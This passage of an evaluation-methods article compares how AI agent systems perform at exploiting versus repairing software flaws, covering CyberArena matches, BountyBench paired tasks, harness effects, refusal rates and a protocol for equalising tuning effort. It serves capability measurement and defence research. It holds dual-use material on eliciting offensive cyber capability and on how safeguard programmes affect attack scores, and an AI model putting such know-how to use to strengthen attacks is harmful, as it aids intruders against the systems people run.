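In CyberArena, unlike in Balassone and colleagues' study, a single agent attacks and defends at the same time, so it has to divide its 20 minutes between the two jobs. It can also use what it learns in one role for the other. In one match, GPT-5.6 Sol ran its own exploit against its repaired service to confirm that the patch worked.

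This removes one inequality, since the attacker no longer lacks the defender's knowledge. But it also makes the role gap harder to measure. An agent that spends most of a round attacking will look weaker at defence than it would if it had the full 20 minutes to defend, so the two scores partly reflect how the agent, or its harness, sets priorities.

### How the league ranks its systems

Playing every pair of systems many times would be expensive, so the organisers chose the matches from which they could learn the most about the ranking. They began with 48 calibration matches and then added batches of 24. After each batch, they re-estimated each system's hidden abilities in attack, defence and availability. The estimates account for each challenge's difficulty and type of flaw, the round number and the winner of the previous round.

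GPT-5.6 Sol came first with an expected score of 78.6, and Claude Opus 5 was second with 73.8. The open model GLM-5.3 was third with 68.5, and the other nine scored between 56.3 and 67.1. But Opus 5 won a larger share of its matches (86%) than Sol (83%). No other system won more than 59%.

The organisers checked the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate strength from wins and losses. The two methods had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.85. For 12 systems without ties, that means they agreed on the order of about 61 of the 66 possible pairs. Bradley–Terry put Opus 5 ahead of Sol, and Opus 5 won three of their eight direct matches, lost two and drew three. The evidence is too close to show which is better.

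The ranking can't show whether AI is better at attack or defence. A system's match score gives equal weight to capturing the opponent's flags, keeping its own flags and staying available. Let *c*<sub>1</sub> be the share of rounds in which system 1 captures a flag from system 2, *c*<sub>2</sub> the reverse, and *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> their availability. The scores are

system 1: (*c*<sub>1</sub> + 1 − *c*<sub>2</sub> + *u*<sub>1</sub>)/3

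system 2: (*c*<sub>2</sub> + 1 − *c*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>)/3

and their sum is (2 + *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>)/3. The capture rates cancel out, because every capture by one side is a loss for the other. If all 12 systems suddenly became twice as good at breaking in, the average score in the league would stay the same as long as availability did.

The scoring also gives a passive system a good chance of doing fairly well. An agent that leaves a working service alone and never attacks would earn two-thirds of the points against an opponent that can't get in. A user who cares only about attack would do better to look at attack ability separately and ignore the overall rank.

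### How much does a live defender reduce attack success?

CyberArena ran the same challenges with and without a defender. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 first attacked undefended services, with two tries per challenge. All three could solve 30 of the 40 challenges. In the third round of live matches on those 30, Sol captured flags 52% of the time, Opus 4.8 37% and GLM-5.3 35%.

These falls of roughly 50 to 65 points suggest that live defence makes a large difference, but other factors probably explain part of them. In a match, the agent must also protect its own service, which leaves less time to attack. The solo test also allowed two tries. If one success was enough, an agent with a 60% chance on each try would solve the challenge 84% of the time with two tries but only 60% of the time with one, even with no defender.

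The choice of challenges adds to this effect because the researchers picked the 30 that all three systems had solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. A better control would put the agent in the same kind of match against an opponent that never patches. The difference between the two results would show how much the opponent's repairs matter.

Speed seems to explain part of Sol's advantage. Its median time to a first patch in the opening round was 2.3 minutes, compared with medians of 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the other systems. After losing a flag in one round, Sol lost one again in the next round 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the others.

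In one match between Sol and Opus 4.8, Sol captured a flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service 30 seconds later. Opus 4.8 found the same flaw and two variants that Sol missed, but it saved all three repairs for a single update, which it installed after 18.9 minutes. By then it had lost the flag. Sol scored in all three rounds and Opus 4.8 in none.

Opus 4.8 had the security knowledge to protect its service, so it failed in this match mainly because it installed its repairs too late. An instruction to install each repair as soon as it passed a test might have helped, and an engineer could add one in a minute. No one has tried this, and installing repairs one at a time might break the service more often. But defence-side elicitation would probably find this kind of timing problem.

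### Comparisons within one harness

The league ranks agent systems, so only some of its comparisons say anything clear about models:

| Comparison | Harnesses | Difference in score | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 over Opus 4.8 | Claude Code for both | 8.8 | Model |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash over 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI for both | 6.5 | Model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol over Claude Opus 5 | Codex and Claude Code | 4.8 | Model and harness |
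| Claude Opus 5 over GLM-5.3 | Claude Code and OpenCode | 5.3 | Model and harness |
| GLM-5.3 over Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCode and Claude Code | 3.5 | Model and harness |

The first two rows suggest that newer models are better at this contest, with a small doubt because the same harness can suit a new model better than an old one. In the other rows, a difference in harness could explain some or all of the lead. The article reports that the open model GLM-5.3 finished ahead of several proprietary models, but its 3.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 might disappear if both ran in OpenCode.

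Running each model in its developer's own harness is still reasonable, because it resembles how customers use the models and developers have a strong incentive to tune their harnesses well. But these harnesses were built mainly for writing software, and the developers have spent different amounts on them. Using them does not give the 12 systems equal elicitation effort, or show that any system has reached its plateau as an attacker or a defender.

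Spending per match also varied, averaging $30.60 for Opus 5, $17.70 for Sol and $4.70 for GLM-5.3. All three had one hour, so 机器之心's table compares them at equal time but not equal spending. GLM-5.3 could run six times for the price of one Opus 5 match, but the league doesn't test whether six GLM-5.3 attempts would do better than one by Opus 5.

### The correlation between attack and defence

Across the league, systems that were good at attack also tended to be good at defence, with a correlation of 0.85. The rank correlation between the two ranking methods was also 0.85, but this is a separate result.

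The high correlation suggests that an evaluator who knows a system's rank in one role can make a good guess at its rank in the other. With only 12 systems, the uncertainty is large, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.96 for the correlation. A high correlation doesn't mean that the two abilities are equal. If every system's defence score fell by 20 points, the role gap would move 20 points towards attack and the correlation would stay the same.

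Part of the correlation may come from the harness. Each system uses the same harness for both roles, so one with good memory and a reliable command line would raise both scores. A generally better model would also raise both. To separate the harness's effect from the model's, the organisers would need to run several models in each harness and several harnesses with each model.

The link was also weaker for particular types of flaw. A system that was unusually good at exploiting one type was not reliably better at repairing it, except in cryptography. Similarly, Opus 4.8 could find more variants of a flaw than its opponent and still lose the flag. An evaluator can't safely skip the defence test just because the attack score is high, especially if the test covers only a few kinds of vulnerability.

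### Adding a defender to a cyber range

A test with a live opponent does not need both sides to attack and defend. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, argue that static ranges offer less resistance as agents improve. They compare attacks on a static range with attacks on one that a defender agent protects. The defender gets a 30-minute head start, and the researchers vary which model they use as the defender.

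This design is good at measuring how much a defender helps. If the attacker's model, harness and run budget stay fixed, the drop in the attacker's success rate measures the combined effect of the defender and its head start. Both measurements are attack scores, so the evaluator doesn't have to put attack and defence on a common scale.

The attacker's elicitation still matters because it limits how far a defender can lower the attacker's score. Suppose a poorly built attacker reaches its goal in 10% of runs on the static range and a well-built one in 90%. A perfect defender could lower the first score by only 10 percentage points but the second by 90. A small drop may therefore mean that the defender is weak or that the attacker was weak to begin with.

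Researchers can also change the defender's model while keeping its harness, instructions and head start the same. The difference in results then shows how much the choice of model matters in that harness. If they also adjusted the harness for the new model, the comparison would have the same problem as CyberArena's comparisons across harnesses.

The head start is harder to interpret. It is realistic in that most companies control their networks long before an intruder arrives. But in 30 minutes a defender can close services and change passwords, and it may win before the attacker has done anything. The result then reflects the defender's preparation more than its ability to respond to an attack.

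An evaluator could separate the effects of preparation and live response with a third condition, in which the defender prepares the range for 30 minutes and then stops. Any further fall in attack success when the defender stays active would come from its live response. This comparison would also show engineers whether to work next on a harness that hardens machines or one that watches for intruders.

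## What do paired exploit-and-repair tasks show?

In a live match, the attacker and the defender often work on different flaws. One may break in through a weak password while the other repairs a web form. A paired task avoids this by giving an agent system one flaw to exploit and, in a separate run, the same flaw to repair. Neither role consistently gets better results. The same model can be better at repairing flaws in one harness and slightly better at exploiting them in another, and models that share a harness can differ in which role they do better.

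### One flaw, two jobs

One of the 40 flaws that Zhang and colleagues collected for BountyBench is in Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Any logged-in user could delete another organisation's project because the code didn't check who owned the project. In the exploit task, the agent gets a report describing the flaw, an account and the ID of a project to delete. It must write a script that deletes the project on the vulnerable version of Lunary but fails on a repaired one, so the agent can't pass by exploiting a different flaw.

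In the patch task, the agent gets the report and edits the code. One successful patch added a single condition to the database command so that it deletes a project only if the user's organisation owns it. The grader restarts the software with the new code, checks that it still works and then tries the known exploit.

If the exploit tasks came from careless hobby projects and the repair tasks from mature software, the role gap would partly reflect that choice. Pairing removes the problem. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails,

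role gap = (*c* − *b*)/*n*,

where *n* is the number of flaws, *c* is the number that the system repaired but did not exploit, and *b* is the number that it exploited but did not repair. Flaws on which it succeeded or failed in both roles cancel out.

The two agents still don't get equal information. In BountyBench, the exploiting agent receives the script that grades its exploit, so it can check its work before submitting. The patching agent never sees the health checks on the running service that count towards its grade.

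Both agents also start from a written report of the flaw, so the paired gap describes only what happens after someone has found it. When agents had to find and exploit a flaw without hints, the best one succeeded on 12.5% of the tasks.

### Do coding harnesses favour repair?

Zhang and colleagues tested eight agent systems, with up to three attempts per task. Three used a commercial coding harness and five used the researchers' own plain harness. The table gives the percentage of the 40 flaws on which each system succeeded:

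| Harness | Model | Exploit | Patch stops the exploit | Patch also keeps the software working | Role gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | o4-mini | 32.5 | 97.5 | 90.0 | +57.5 |
| Codex | o3-high | 47.5 | 97.5 | 90.0 | +42.5 |
| Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5 | 100.0 | 87.5 | +30.0 |
| Plain | DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 | +12.5 |
| Plain | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0 | 72.5 | 45.0 | +5.0 |
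| Plain | o3-high | 37.5 | 50.0 | 35.0 | −2.5 |
| Plain | GPT-4.1 | 55.0 | 85.0 | 50.0 | −5.0 |
| Plain | Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 67.5 | 85.0 | 60.0 | −7.5 |

The role gap uses the official patch score, which also requires working software. On average, the coding-harness systems exploited about as many flaws as the plain-harness systems (45.8% versus 47.5%) but patched far more (89.2% versus 48.0%).

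o3-high provides the best evidence that the harness matters, because the same model ran in both the plain harness and Codex. Moving it from the plain harness to Codex raised its exploit score by 10 points and its patch score by 55. If we treat the plain harness as the shared baseline, these are the attacker's and the defender's harness gains, and together they move the role gap from −2.5 to +42.5. The defender's gain is larger than the 41 points GPT-4o gained on InterCode-CTF from a better attack harness.

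The gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shifts in the same direction, although extended thinking clouds that comparison.

Part of the patching gain probably comes from a Codex tool that accepts file changes in a fixed format, checks them before applying them and returns a clear error if something is wrong. In the plain harness, GPT-4.1 used about two dozen commands on one flaw in the machine-learning platform MLflow, and many of them were failed attempts to apply its own patch. Adding only the Codex tool to the plain harness would show how much of the 55 points the tool accounts for.

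The plain harness allowed only 50 model calls and 8,192 tokens of input, while the coding harnesses limited neither. A short input is a serious handicap in a large codebase, much as the five-action memory was on InterCode-CTF. Low spending doesn't seem to be the problem, since the patch attempts by o3-high cost $298 in the plain harness and an estimated $45 in Codex.

Many plain-harness patches stopped the exploit but broke something else. Claude's patches stopped the exploit on 34 flaws, but ten of them failed the tests of whether the software still worked. For o4-mini in Codex, 3 of the 39 patches that stopped the exploit failed these tests. If the benchmark had ignored broken software, all five plain-harness systems would have scored higher on defence than on attack, by 12.5 to 32.5 points.

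Some of these losses look avoidable. The codebase contained many of the grader's tests, so a harness could have made the agent run them before submitting. Claude often tested its work in the attack role, trying 20 of its 27 successful exploits before submitting them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this habit to its thinking mode, but they didn't run the same harness with thinking switched off.

Refusals slightly distort the comparison. o3-high refused 14.1% of all runs in Codex and 0.37% in the plain harness, so its 10-point attack gain is probably an underestimate.

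With only 40 flaws, chance could also have affected the scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the projects and their flaws. They counted a difference as significant only if the two confidence intervals didn't overlap, which is a strict test. Both Codex systems patched significantly more than every plain-harness system, but no difference in exploit scores was significant. This is good evidence that Codex came with better patching, but little evidence about whether it helps or hurts exploitation.

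### Five unpublished environments

Most of the BountyBench flaws became public in 2024 or 2025, and a model's training data may have covered some of them. This could help one role more than the other, for example if the fix is public but no working exploit is. Heldt and colleagues tried to avoid this exposure by using five software environments whose flaws had no public write-up or repair. They had investigated four of the flaws themselves and built the fifth environment as a variant of a protocol. Some of the flaws were still unpatched when the agents attempted them.

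A program graded each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and repairs also had to preserve the software's functions. Averaged over seven agent systems, the results were:

| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Role gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

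The average gap is −0.164, which favours attack. But the study also included two environments built around weaknesses in cryptography, and both favoured repair, by 0.596 and 0.204. An evaluator could make the average favour either side by choosing different software. Heldt and colleagues picked software they knew well enough to check the repairs, so their average doesn't represent software in general.

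No system earned any credit for repair in environments C and D0, so the gap there is just the attack score with a minus sign. It doesn't measure how close the defenders came to a partial repair. A better repair harness could have improved their work considerably without changing the score.

### Four models in one harness

Four of the seven systems used the same version of OpenCode, an open-source coding harness:

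| Harness | Model | Attack score | Repair score | Role gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.044 | 0.217 | +0.172 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.3 | 0.593 | 0.315 | −0.278 |
| OpenCode | Kimi K3 | 0.519 | 0.130 | −0.389 |
| OpenCode | Qwen3.8 Max | 0.533 | 0.000 | −0.533 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.133 | 0.233 | +0.100 |
| Codex | Daybreak Blue alias | 0.133 | 0.200 | +0.067 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 0.600 | 0.217 | −0.383 |

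Within OpenCode, the gap ranges from +0.172 for Gemini to −0.533 for Qwen, so the harness alone doesn't determine whether a model scores higher at attack or repair. Gemini has the only positive gap of the four because its attacks almost never succeeded. Its repair score matches that of Opus 5, which has one of the largest gaps in favour of attack.

Each row averages only nine or ten comparisons, so the small positive gaps are fragile. Sol's +0.100 equals full credit on one extra repair in ten. Several results would have to change to reverse the large negative gaps.

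Both Codex rows have low attack scores. Refusals are an obvious possible cause, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused most attack runs in the first tests by Kassianik and colleagues. The row labelled Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders, seems to offer a check. Its attack score should be higher if safeguards were holding Sol back and the programme removed them, but it is exactly the same as the other row's.

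But this doesn't rule out refusals, because by OpenAI's own figures Sol answered almost no advanced cyber requests through Daybreak Blue either. We would expect equal scores if the model refused in both rows, but also if the tasks were too hard for it. Heldt and colleagues give no refusal counts for these rows in the paper. A count of the attack runs that ended before the first tool call would help show whether the model refused or failed.

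### A weaker attacker can look like a better defender

Heldt and colleagues also gave three agent systems 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. Both roles received the same crash diagnostics. Because this set is much larger, they could estimate the uncertainty by resampling the 46 code repositories that the flaws came from:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs that succeeded | Role gap, in points (95% interval) |
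|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 (−1.8 to +15.1) |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 (−18.0 to −5.0) |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 (−38.0 to −6.8) |

GPT-5.5 repaired slightly more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model with a positive gap. GPT-5.5's gap is lower because it attacked much better, so the gap alone could mislead someone choosing a model for defence. The difference between the two gaps is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 9.3 to 26.0 points).

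A company that needs a defender should compare repair scores rather than role gaps. Among the seven systems tested on the unpublished tasks, GLM-5.3 had the highest repair score, although its role gap is −0.278. A company choosing by role gap would have picked Gemini, which scored lower on repair.

The mix of flaws also affects the result. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 14 more flaws than it successfully attacked. Six of that difference came from 30 out-of-bounds writes, and only one from 113 out-of-bounds reads. Opus 4.7's success rate was about 17 percentage points lower for repair than for attack on both of these types. On 20 use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has released, it succeeded at every attack but only 11 repairs, a difference of 45 points. Its overall gap would have been much larger on a benchmark with more flaws of this type. Another model assigned the flaw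 types, so a few of the labels may be wrong.

### The same hint may not help both roles

An evaluator might try to treat the roles equally by giving both the same extra information. Heldt and colleagues tested this with hints about where to look in the source code. Across the unpublished environments, the hints raised the average repair score by 0.111 in A and B and by 0.188 in D1, and made no difference in C and D0.

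They also ran a smaller, more controlled experiment on GPT-6 Sol in Codex, through Daybreak Blue. It had 50 planned runs, of which 45 gave a usable result. The researchers compared runs that differed in the hint but matched in environment, role and repetition number:

| Role | Matched pairs | Better with the hint | Worse | Tied | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | +0.111 |
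| Attack | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −0.095 |

In the only repair pair where the scores differed, both agents stopped the original exploit. The agent with the hint scored 1 because it also blocked the other attacks in the test and kept the software working. The agent without the hint scored 0.

Taken at face value, giving both roles the hint would move the gap about 0.21 towards defence. This is plausible because a defender who knows where the flaw is knows what to edit, while an attacker still has to construct an input that reaches it. But the estimate depends on only four pairs whose results changed. Heldt and colleagues also found that provider or configuration settings differed in five attack pairs they inspected, while the repair pairs they inspected matched.

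### Self-review for the defender only

In the same experiment, the message asking repair agents to review their work included either generic or structured instructions. The scores were the same in eight of nine matched pairs. In the other pair, the score was 0 with generic instructions and 0.833 with structured ones, so the average improvement across all nine pairs was 0.093.

Six of the eight ties were at zero, where the task may have been too hard for any review instruction to help. The study also had no group without a review message, so we can't tell whether self-review helps at all. The researchers confirmed that the message arrived in only 10 of the 30 repair runs.

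The bigger problem for comparing roles is that the paper describes this message only for repairs, so the attacker apparently didn't get that elicitation. The message didn't add to the run budget, because the agent had to work within its remaining time and resources. But an attacker that stops too early might also benefit from a reminder to test its exploit or try another route.

Such a small addition could matter because the two roles' scores were close. Over 15 matched pairs, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.200 on repair and 0.133 on attack, so repair was 0.067 higher. Repair scored higher in three pairs, attack scored higher in three, and nine were tied. All three pairs where repair scored higher came from environment A. Without that environment, attack averaged 0.167 higher than repair.

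### Repairs that stop one exploit but not the next

A repair can block the known exploit but leave another way in. Heldt and colleagues looked for this in a separate set of sessions, in which attackers and defenders took turns on the same software. They examined 524 periods in which the defender's code stayed unchanged, the original exploit no longer worked, and they had tested at least one other exploit. In 92 of these periods (17.6%), another exploit succeeded.

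In some of the periods, the defender was still working on the code, so that figure is not the failure rate of finished repairs. Many of the periods also came from the same sessions, so they aren't independent.

The sessions also included 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code and the attacker then responded. The attacker won 115 of them. It could read the patch before looking for a way around it, and in one round that the researchers reviewed, it did so. But the attacker also won if the defender's repair didn't build or broke the software. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so we don't know how many of the 115 wins involved a successful attack on a working repair.

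GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 175 of the 209 known flaws and exploited 161, but its repairs were tested only against each flaw's known exploit. If new exploits defeated 14 of those repairs, or 8%, its lead in repairs over attacks would disappear. We can't apply the 17.6% figure to these repairs, because it comes from different software and includes unfinished work, but it is reason enough to test them again before treating the lead as real.

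A stricter test for attackers would have the opposite effect, because going from triggering a flaw to controlling a machine can take much more work.

### What a shared flaw and harness control for

When both roles work on the same flaw, neither gets an easier piece of software. But the information, grading and refusals can still differ, so sharing a flaw doesn't make the two tasks comparable. The gap between exploit and repair results is also specific to the flaws tested, as the difference between use-after-free and out-of-bounds flaws shows.

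A shared harness makes it easier to compare models but can't show whether the harness favours attack or repair. Heldt and colleagues didn't run any model in two harnesses on the unpublished tasks, so we can't tell how much the four OpenCode gaps would change in another harness. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly say that their comparisons in *CyberDual*, a contest between attacking and code-reviewing agents, don't control for the reviewers' prompts, harnesses or budgets.

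A coding harness can help repair more than attack and still leave attack ahead. Opus 5's gap of −0.383 in Claude Code is therefore consistent with the idea that coding harnesses favour repair, because its gap might have been even lower in a plain harness.

The plain harness in BountyBench isn't a neutral baseline either. Zhang and colleagues based it on the agent from the Cybench hacking benchmark, so BountyBench compares a harness derived from a hacking agent with harnesses designed for editing code. Some of the 45-point shift for o3-high may come from the plain harness being poor at patching, and some from Codex being unusually good at it.

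Neither study reports how many engineering hours went into each role. If someone spent a month improving the plain harness for exploitation and another month improving it for repair, the gap on the same 40 flaws might fall outside the range in the table.

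## How can an evaluator equalise the effort?

An evaluator can get close to equal effort by settling the rules before tuning starts, giving both roles the same opportunity to improve, and freezing the harnesses before the scored run. None of the comparisons described so far did all of this. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. State the question and the meaning of equal effort that fits it.
2. Split each role's tasks into development tasks and held-out tasks.
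3. Run both roles in a shared baseline harness.
4. Give each role the same budget for improvements.
5. Stop tuning by a rule fixed in advance.
6. Freeze the harnesses.
7. Score both roles on the held-out tasks.

The choice in step 1 affects steps 4 and 5. If equal effort means an equal budget, tuning stops when the budget runs out. If it means that both roles reach their plateau, the budget is only an upper limit, and the stopping rule has to detect the plateau.

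The evaluator should record these choices in a form that nobody can change unnoticed. *TRIZᵃ* (2026) does this with a contract that lists the data splits, the number of candidates allowed, the measures of success and the stopping rule. A program computes a short fingerprint from the contract's text. Any later change to the text produces a different fingerprint and counts as a new protocol.

Fixing the rules in advance doesn't prevent every kind of bias. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) fixed the rules of each experiment before anyone saw its results, but acknowledges that a chain of experiments, each prompted by the last, is weaker evidence than one study planned in full. An evaluator who keeps rerunning the procedure under new rules until the gap between attacker and defender looks right has even weaker evidence.

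### Splitting the tasks

Engineers can see a plateau in held-out scores, but if they check those scores after every change, they are in effect tuning on the held-out tasks. The evaluator should therefore hold back a checking set, which engineers can use to choose between versions and decide when to stop, and a final set, which nobody uses until the scored run.

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) shows what can happen without a checking set. In its first version, tuning stopped after two perfect rounds on the training tasks, and one run stopped this way succeeded only 70% of the time on held-out tasks. The researchers later based both stopping and selection on five cases that the agent never saw.

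The final set matters because the best score on the checking set is partly luck. Suppose ten versions of a harness are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 checking tasks. On average, the best scorer will look about 12 points better than it is. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a test of AI research agents, handles this by saving every version and running only the one with the best development score on the test set.

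If both roles work on the same flaws, each flaw should be in the same group, tuning or scoring, for both roles. Otherwise an engineer could study a flaw while tuning the attacker and then use that knowledge to improve a defender that is then scored on the same flaw. Flaws from the same codebase should also be in the same group.

Defenders may need held-out environments as well as held-out tasks. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) recorded one simulated ransomware attack in three log formats and gave the logs to two simple rule-based defenders. Both detected all five stages in every format. But in the third format, which splits a program and its network connection into separate records, one defender named the responsible program in only three stages. The other joined the records and named the right program in all five.

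An engineer who tuned the first defender on either of the other formats would have seen a perfect score and stopped. These results come from one small scenario without a language model, so they don't show how common the problem is. They are still a good reason to hold back at least one log format, operating system or network layout from tuning.

### Choosing the baseline and freezing the result

The shared baseline harness should contain as little as possible that could favour one role. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, mini-swe-agent, has about 100 lines of code, one command-line tool and a full conversation history. It was designed for repairing software, so it may not be completely neutral, but it has no special tools for editing code or hacking.

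Freezing a harness means fixing all of its parts as well as its prompt, because a change to any part could change the score. Barbaste and colleagues divide a harness into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety permissions, the coordination of sub-agents and the extensions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends freezing and fingerprinting each version before anyone draws the tasks for its evaluation.

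Some harnesses, including Codex, can carry notes from one session to the next, so an attacker agent using one could learn from the first scored tasks and do better on the later ones. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) distinguishes methods that finish optimising a harness before deployment from those that keep adapting during the evaluation. If an evaluator allows adaptation during the evaluation, elicitation continues during the scored run, and both roles should have the same chance to adapt. Otherwise, the evaluator should clear the harness's memory before every run.

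The model can also change while the harness stays frozen. Such a change might explain the drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's defence score in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues. Mixing attack and defence runs on the same days would stop it from affecting only one role.

### When to stop tuning

Under a plateau rule, engineers might stop when three improvements in a row each add less than two points on the checking set. But a gain of two points is usually too small to measure. With one attempt at each of 40 tasks and a 50% chance of success per task, luck alone typically moves a score by about 8 points. Engineers could therefore stop work on one role after a few unlucky results and continue on the other after a few lucky ones.

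Larger validation sets and repeated attempts reduce the noise, but every attempt costs money. Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) argue in *SelfOp* that this cost pushes developers towards small validation sets, which are unreliable guides to real performance. Checking results repeatedly creates another problem, because an ordinary confidence interval assumes that the evaluator decided in advance when to look. *TRIZᵃ* recommends intervals that stay valid however often the evaluator looks and whenever they stop. These intervals are wider, so the evaluator needs more data to detect the same gain.

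Ullah and colleagues do not use a checking set. Their system examines failed and successful runs, proposes lessons for the agent, and stops when new lessons become repetitive or apply to too few tasks. Skipping the checking set saves runs, but the stopping rule only shows that one method no longer produces useful suggestions.

Every plateau rule also needs an upper limit, and the evaluator should record whether the plateau or the limit ended the work. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) points out that reaching an iteration limit shows that the budget ran out, not that the job was complete. If the attacker reached a plateau but the defender hit the limit, the defender might still have been improving, so the final gap between them isn't a comparison of plateaus.

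### Running every model in every harness

A crossed design runs every model in every harness and in both roles. The evaluator can then separate how good the model is, how much the harness helps, and whether the harness helps one role more than the other, which the CyberArena league mixed together.

In a coding contest, *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) paired each of three models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code) with each of three harnesses (mini-swe-agent, Codex and Claude Code). None of the models comes from the developer of Codex or Claude Code, so none had the advantage of its developer's own harness.

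The three harnesses earned 52%, 50% and 48% of the available points, but they may still differ in performance. Each pair met in only 90 turns, which Minn and colleagues calculate is too few to detect differences smaller than about 20 percentage points. Even a fair crossed design can therefore be too small to show whether the harnesses differ.

Crossing doesn't guarantee that each model gets its best harness either. A harness tuned on one model may suit that model better than others. The evaluator can tune harnesses separately for each model, which multiplies the engineering work, or use the same tuned harnesses for all models, which leaves some further from their plateau.

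### Letting the teams swap roles

If one team builds the attacker and another builds the defender, the result may depend on which team is better. In role swapping, each team does both jobs. The main SWE-Duel tournament is an example, although it tests planting and repairing bugs instead of breaking into computers.

Before the tournament, each agent system adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it. The existing tests and the tests for the new feature must still pass, while a secret set of tests must detect the bug. A fresh session of the same system then has to repair the code without being told about the bug. If it fails, the task is thrown out because it may be impossible.

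A match between systems A and B then works like this:

1. B reviews A's code without being told that it contains a bug.
2. The grader runs the existing tests, the feature tests and the secret bug tests on B's version. B gets the point if all of them pass, and A gets it otherwise.
3. The two systems swap roles, and A reviews B's code on the same project.
4. If a system produced no valid task for that project, its opponent gets the point for that turn.
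5. After all 15 projects, or 30 turns, the system with more points wins.

Swapping roles gives each system the same number of turns as attacker and defender, on the same projects. This makes the comparison between A and B fairer, but it doesn't equalise the effort spent on attack and defence. If both teams spent most of their engineering time on attack, every match would still be between a well-built attacker and a neglected defender.

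An evaluator also can't infer the role gap from the win rates. Reviewers won 87.9% of the 1,500 turns, but the requirement that authors repair their own bugs had already removed the hardest bugs. With a looser requirement, reviewers would probably have won less often.

The tournament shows how a harness can affect two roles differently. Claude Opus 4.8 won 27.3% of its bug-planting turns in mini-swe-agent and 7.3% in Claude Code, while its win rates as a reviewer were almost equal, at 88.7% and 87.3%. Opus produced only 15 tasks in each harness, so a few unusually good bugs could account for much of the difference in bug-planting.

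### Giving both roles the same automated search

An evaluator can also equalise effort by replacing the engineers with a program that improves harnesses and running it for the same number of rounds in each role. The rounds are easy to count, whereas engineers may work late or get help from colleagues, which is harder to track.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built such a program for coding agents. They started from a bare harness with one command-line tool and ran ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. In each round:

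1. The agent attempts every task at least twice.
2. A second agent reads the records and looks for the causes of success and failure.
3. A third agent edits the harness and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break.
4. The next round tests those predictions, and the program reverses edits that didn't work.

All three agents used GPT-5.4. The score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex. Lin and colleagues then added individual parts of the improved harness to the original one:

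| Harness | Score | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | – |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All new parts | 77.0% | +7.3 |

Middleware is code that intervenes while the agent works, for example to force a final check before the agent finishes. The three positive changes add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3, partly because several parts made the agent repeat the same checks. The smallest changes amount to about two tasks each, so they may be due to chance.

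These results come from coding tasks, and the best parts for an attacker or a defender could be different. They suggest an evaluator who lets engineers change only the prompt may miss most of the possible gain. Written advice can still help, though. The new memory consisted of 12 specific lessons, while the system prompt contained 79 lines of general working rules.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that the program tuned and scored the harness on the same 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of 500 coding tasks, the tuned harness scored 75.6% and the original 75.2%, a difference of two tasks, though the tuned harness used 12% fewer tokens. Lin and colleagues conclude that the harness contains general engineering experience, and it also helped other models on Terminal-Bench 2. But the SWE-bench result is little evidence that it raises the success rate on new tasks.

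*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found a similar limit in a harness that a program had improved using three system-optimisation tasks. The improvements helped most on those three tasks, helped less on other tasks of the same kind, and showed no clear gain on unrelated ones. Adding tasks may not solve this, since *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) reports that larger task pools don't consistently produce better harnesses with existing methods.

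The search in *Agentic Harness Engineering* was also poor at predicting which tasks its edits would break. It predicted only 11% of them, compared with about half of the tasks that the edits fixed. This could be a problem in defence, where an edit that helps the agent find more flaws might also make it break more services. The program should therefore run the availability checks after every edit.

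### Automated search for cyber agents

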